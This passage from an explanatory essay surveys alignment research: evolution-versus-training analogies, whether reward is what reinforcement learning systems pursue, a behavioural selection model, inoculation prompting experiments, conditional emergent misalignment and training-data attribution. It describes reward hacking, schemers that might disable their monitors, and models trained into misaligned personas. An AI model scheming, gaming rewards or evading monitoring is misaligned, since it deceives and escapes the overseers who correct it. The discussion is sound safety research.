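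The phrase "evolution selected humans for reproductive success" also obscures a difference between evolution and gradient descent. Selection can spread a desire only if some individuals already have it and their offspring inherit it. If none of our ancestors had a heritable desire to maximise their descendants, selection could not have favoured it over hunger or love. Gradient descent does not need a suitable variant to exist first, because it alters the model directly. The absence of this desire in humans could therefore reflect a shortage of variants, in which case it would be weak evidence about training.

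Quintin Pope makes a more detailed objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly grow and the methods that kept it behaving as intended stop working. Pope argues that evolution works on two levels, with genes changing a little in each generation and each brain learning throughout its owner's life. At two updates a second for 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step that evolution takes. Death then erases that learning, except for what culture passes on. AI developers instead put most of their computing power into adjusting one large network, and they keep the result.

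Pope counts ancient and modern humans as separate training runs, because a child born today learns from today's surroundings. On this view, people's behaviour in modern cities is not an example of a trained system entering new surroundings. This is a good objection to step 3 if step 3 is meant to describe the same kind of failure as CoinRun, where one network with fixed parameters was run on new levels. The objection is less convincing for preferences that hardly depend on experience, such as a newborn's preference for sweet tastes, and it does not affect the CoinRun result.

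Pope illustrates the point with an imaginary company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. He says other carmakers have almost nothing to learn from its failures. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks us to suppose that companies using landmines as hubcaps had also won a dominant market share and built the world's most functional cars. A commenter replied that the example was meant to show two situations that look alike but have completely different causal structures.

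Their disagreement is partly about when a resemblance is good evidence. If many unrelated processes had produced intelligent systems, we could count how often the systems' aims differed from what the processes favoured, and forecast from that frequency without understanding the mechanism. Evolution is a single case, so a forecast from it must rely mainly on the mechanism. Pope is right to demand a mechanism, but his title claims too much, because a single case can refute the assumption that a process always produces systems that aim at what it favours.

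### What reward reinforces

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner uses the human case in this way to dispute the belief that reinforcement learning will produce systems whose main aim is reward itself. Given a choice between getting reward without completing its task and completing the task without reward, such a system would reliably choose the reward. Turner argues that because evolution selected for fitness without producing creatures that mainly pursue fitness, we cannot infer that a system selected for high reward will pursue reward.

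Turner starts from what the training program does with a reward. Suppose somebody presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward comes, the robot's network is processing information about the rubbish and the bin, so the program's adjustments strengthen the processes that recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later discovers that the button triggers these adjustments, it will not necessarily try to press the button, because thoughts about the button did not produce its earlier successes.

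Reward also correlates with many other things. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one, then training that favours reward equally favours reaching red objects. This correlation alone shows that a high reward does not reveal a system's goal. Turner's prediction that systems will mostly come to pursue things like tidying up also depends on a causal premise about which processes the adjustments strengthen. Turner offers it as a working model, admits being unsure of it, and does not rule out systems that value reward strongly.

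Turner later restricted the essay's claim to methods that adjust a policy directly from the rewards for its actions, without a model of what those actions will lead to. Langosco and colleagues used such a method, and their agent ran past the only thing that earned reward. This only weakly supports the claim, because a small network that learned to run right probably had no representation of reward to pursue. A language model may have been trained on a great deal of text about reward and training before its reinforcement learning begins, and Turner had not yet analysed how this would change the outcome.

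The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published in December 2025, covers such systems. It starts from "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever in an AI model's thinking leads it to choose certain actions, and follows the consequences of those actions through a causal graph. A pattern may lead the AI model to write code that passes a test, the test result may raise the reward, and the reward may lead the training program to strengthen the pattern. A pattern's actions can therefore help it to keep influencing the AI model after training. The behavioural selection model predicts that the patterns that do most to bring about their own influence are the most likely to have it.

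A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that could do equally well in training. Fitness-seekers value reward, or their own continued influence, for its own sake. Schemers want influence as a means to some other long-term goal. Kludges are collections of narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing users, that happened to work in training. If there is a single best way to behave in training, all three produce that behaviour, including any reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend).

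They would differ afterwards. A schemer might try to disable the systems that monitor it, while a kludge tuned to its training tasks would be unlikely to carry out a competent plan of a kind it had never practised. We therefore cannot tell from watching a model cheat on a test whether it was pursuing the reward.

Like Otsuka's graph of genes, traits and offspring, the causal graph shows which changes should make a difference, in this case changes to training. If reward hacking stopped earning reward, for example, patterns that led to it would lose their advantage. But when fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges are equally successful, the graph can't be used to predict which of them training will produce. That depends on how easily each pattern arises, which the counting argument about goals also left out. The post acknowledges that the model omits reflection and deliberation, which might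 be the main influences on an AI system's motives. It adds that motives are also likely to change after training, as systems communicate with one another and acquire longer memories, much as human culture has changed what people want.

### Changing the instructions in training

Some of the clearest evidence about what training teaches comes from experiments that keep a model's answers the same but change the accompanying instructions. Two groups independently developed this method and published it in October 2025 under the same name, inoculation prompting. During training, researchers add an instruction that asks for an unwanted behaviour, and they leave it out afterwards.

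In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained the language model GPT-4.1 on short mathematics problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then wrote in capitalised Spanish even when users asked about other subjects. The researchers repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each problem. When tested without that instruction, the resulting model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When they trained with an instruction about capitals instead, the model wrote in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

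In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. The ordinary trained model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish training answers came with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

The answers were identical in the compared runs, so they cannot explain why the models generalised differently. Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. A simplified calculation illustrates this by treating the choice of language as a single decision and measuring the error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of Spanish. The derivative of this error with respect to the model's score for Spanish is *p* − 1. If the model has a 5% chance of using Spanish, the derivative is −0.95. If the instruction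 has raised the chance to 99%, the derivative is −0.01, so the same answer pushes the model towards Spanish about a hundredth as hard.

Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by changing what an instruction meant to a smaller model. They taught the model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than an explicit instruction to write in capitals, so the results only partly support the explanation.

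In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to four cases where the training data rewarded a mistake. In one, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had scores of 3 or 4, and the rest scored 0 to 2. A model trained on them did badly on new reviews with the pattern reversed. It did much better when the training instructions said that reviews mentioning ambience score higher, and the best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead helped much less. In effect, telling the model about the misleading pattern during training largely kept it from learning to rely on that pattern.

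In another case, Wichers and colleagues trained a model entirely on code that passed the one test the model could see but did not solve the problem in general. They tried four training instructions that asked for such code. After training with two of them, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one about the choice of programming language, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from using different instructions in training and testing.

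They also compared how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training with how well it prevented the behaviour afterwards. In four cases, the correlations were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90. Judging by their squares, differences in the strength of the instructions account for between about a third and four-fifths of the variation in their effects. In a fifth case, no instruction brought out the behaviour beforehand, so the comparison could not help in choosing between them. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with mistaken users, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction far less effective.

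These experiments show that the instructions cause a difference in what a model does under ordinary conditions. They do not show that the unwanted behaviour has gone. Training can instead tie the behaviour to particular cues, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Several ways of preventing it looked successful until the test questions resembled the training data:

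| Training | Bad answers to ordinary questions | Bad answers with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless conversations | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching purposes | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless examples | near 0% | 0.41% |

In the first, second and fourth rows, the cue was an instruction to format answers like computer code. In the third, it was a statement that the answer was for a class.

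Inoculation prompting left similar traces. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the format of those 90 answers. When the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" was added during training, most of the models rarely or never made the claim. But the rate rose to nearly 100% when the test repeated that instruction. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the claim back. These rates do not describe the method in general, because a second, differently worded inoculating instruction prevented the claim in every run unless the test used something very close to it.

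Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models. They say that its November 2025 study of reward hacking, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, found that the method substantially reduced wider misalignment. In reinforcement learning, models learn from their own answers, whereas the experiments above used answers from other sources. Dubiński and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under the inoculating instruction, then trained it on those answers. When they repeated the instruction in the test, 11.6% of its answers to the usual test questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Similar or opposite instructions no longer produced any misaligned answers. But training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not substantially help, so the improvement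 may not carry over to other systems.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined what inoculation leaves behind by comparing the internal activity of Qwen2.5 models under different prompts. The more closely a prompt's effect on that activity resembled the effect of the training instructions, the more strongly the prompt tended to bring back the suppressed behaviour. Similarity of wording predicted this less well. The paper acknowledges that this is a correlation. Showing that the internal state causes the behaviour to return would require intervening on that state.

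*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented word to mark examples of risky advice. Models trained on the marked examples still picked up harmless features of style, such as writing in German, while the misalignment spread less, so they had not simply learned to ignore whatever was marked. But ordinary inoculation prompting suppressed the misalignment more effectively.

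### Removing data and training again

A more direct way to find out whether certain examples caused a behaviour is to remove them and train again. Suppose eight of ten models trained with the examples show the behaviour, and three of ten trained without them do. The examples then appear to raise its probability from 30% to 80%. With so few runs, this difference of 50 percentage points has a standard error of about 19 points, which more runs would reduce.

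Nobody can retrain a large model once for every example in its data, so researchers look for ways to estimate which examples matter. This is called training-data attribution. One simple estimate compares gradients. Suppose a model has two parameters, and that its error on a training example has the gradient (2, 1). With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on this example changes the parameters by −0.02 and −0.01. If the error on some test question has the gradient (1, 3), the step changes that error by about

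−0.02 × 1 − 0.01 × 3 = −0.05

The example therefore helped the model learn the answer. An example with the gradient (3, −1) would have made no difference, because its two effects would have cancelled. But the estimate covers only one step, and later steps may undo or enlarge the example's effect.

*DATE-LM* (2025) checks such estimates by retraining. Its test data contain planted falsehoods, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy", and a trained model repeats some of them. Each attribution method ranks the training examples by their estimated influence. The researchers then remove the ten highest-ranked examples for each person or thing concerned, train again, and count how often the new model repeats the falsehoods. Removing these examples reduced the repetition more than removing those chosen by simpler baseline methods. This is good evidence that the highest-ranked examples helped cause the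 repetition and did not just resemble the model's answers.

Planted falsehoods are easier to trace by removing data, because a few identifiable examples teach each one. The CoinRun agent's tendency to run right can't be traced to any ten levels, because the coin was at the right in all of them. Removing data can also miss a cause that has a substitute. If two documents are each enough to teach a model the same falsehood, the model will still learn it when only one is removed, so a test that removes them one at a time would miss the influence of both. Removing them together would reveal it.

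Retraining also measures how data affect the probability of a behaviour, whereas people often want to know why a particular model misbehaved. In the example with ten models in each group, eight of those trained with the suspect data showed the behaviour, but so did three of those trained without them. The comparison shows that the data raise the probability of the behaviour, but not which of the eight models would have behaved well without the data. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) separates the effect of removing data, averaged over many training runs, from the explanation of one trained model. To explain a single model, it proposes models whose predictions depend on a small number of internal components, each linked to training examples. A researcher can change a component and see whether the behaviour changes. That shows how the finished model produces the behaviour, but it takes retraining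 to find out whether the model would have learned it without those examples.
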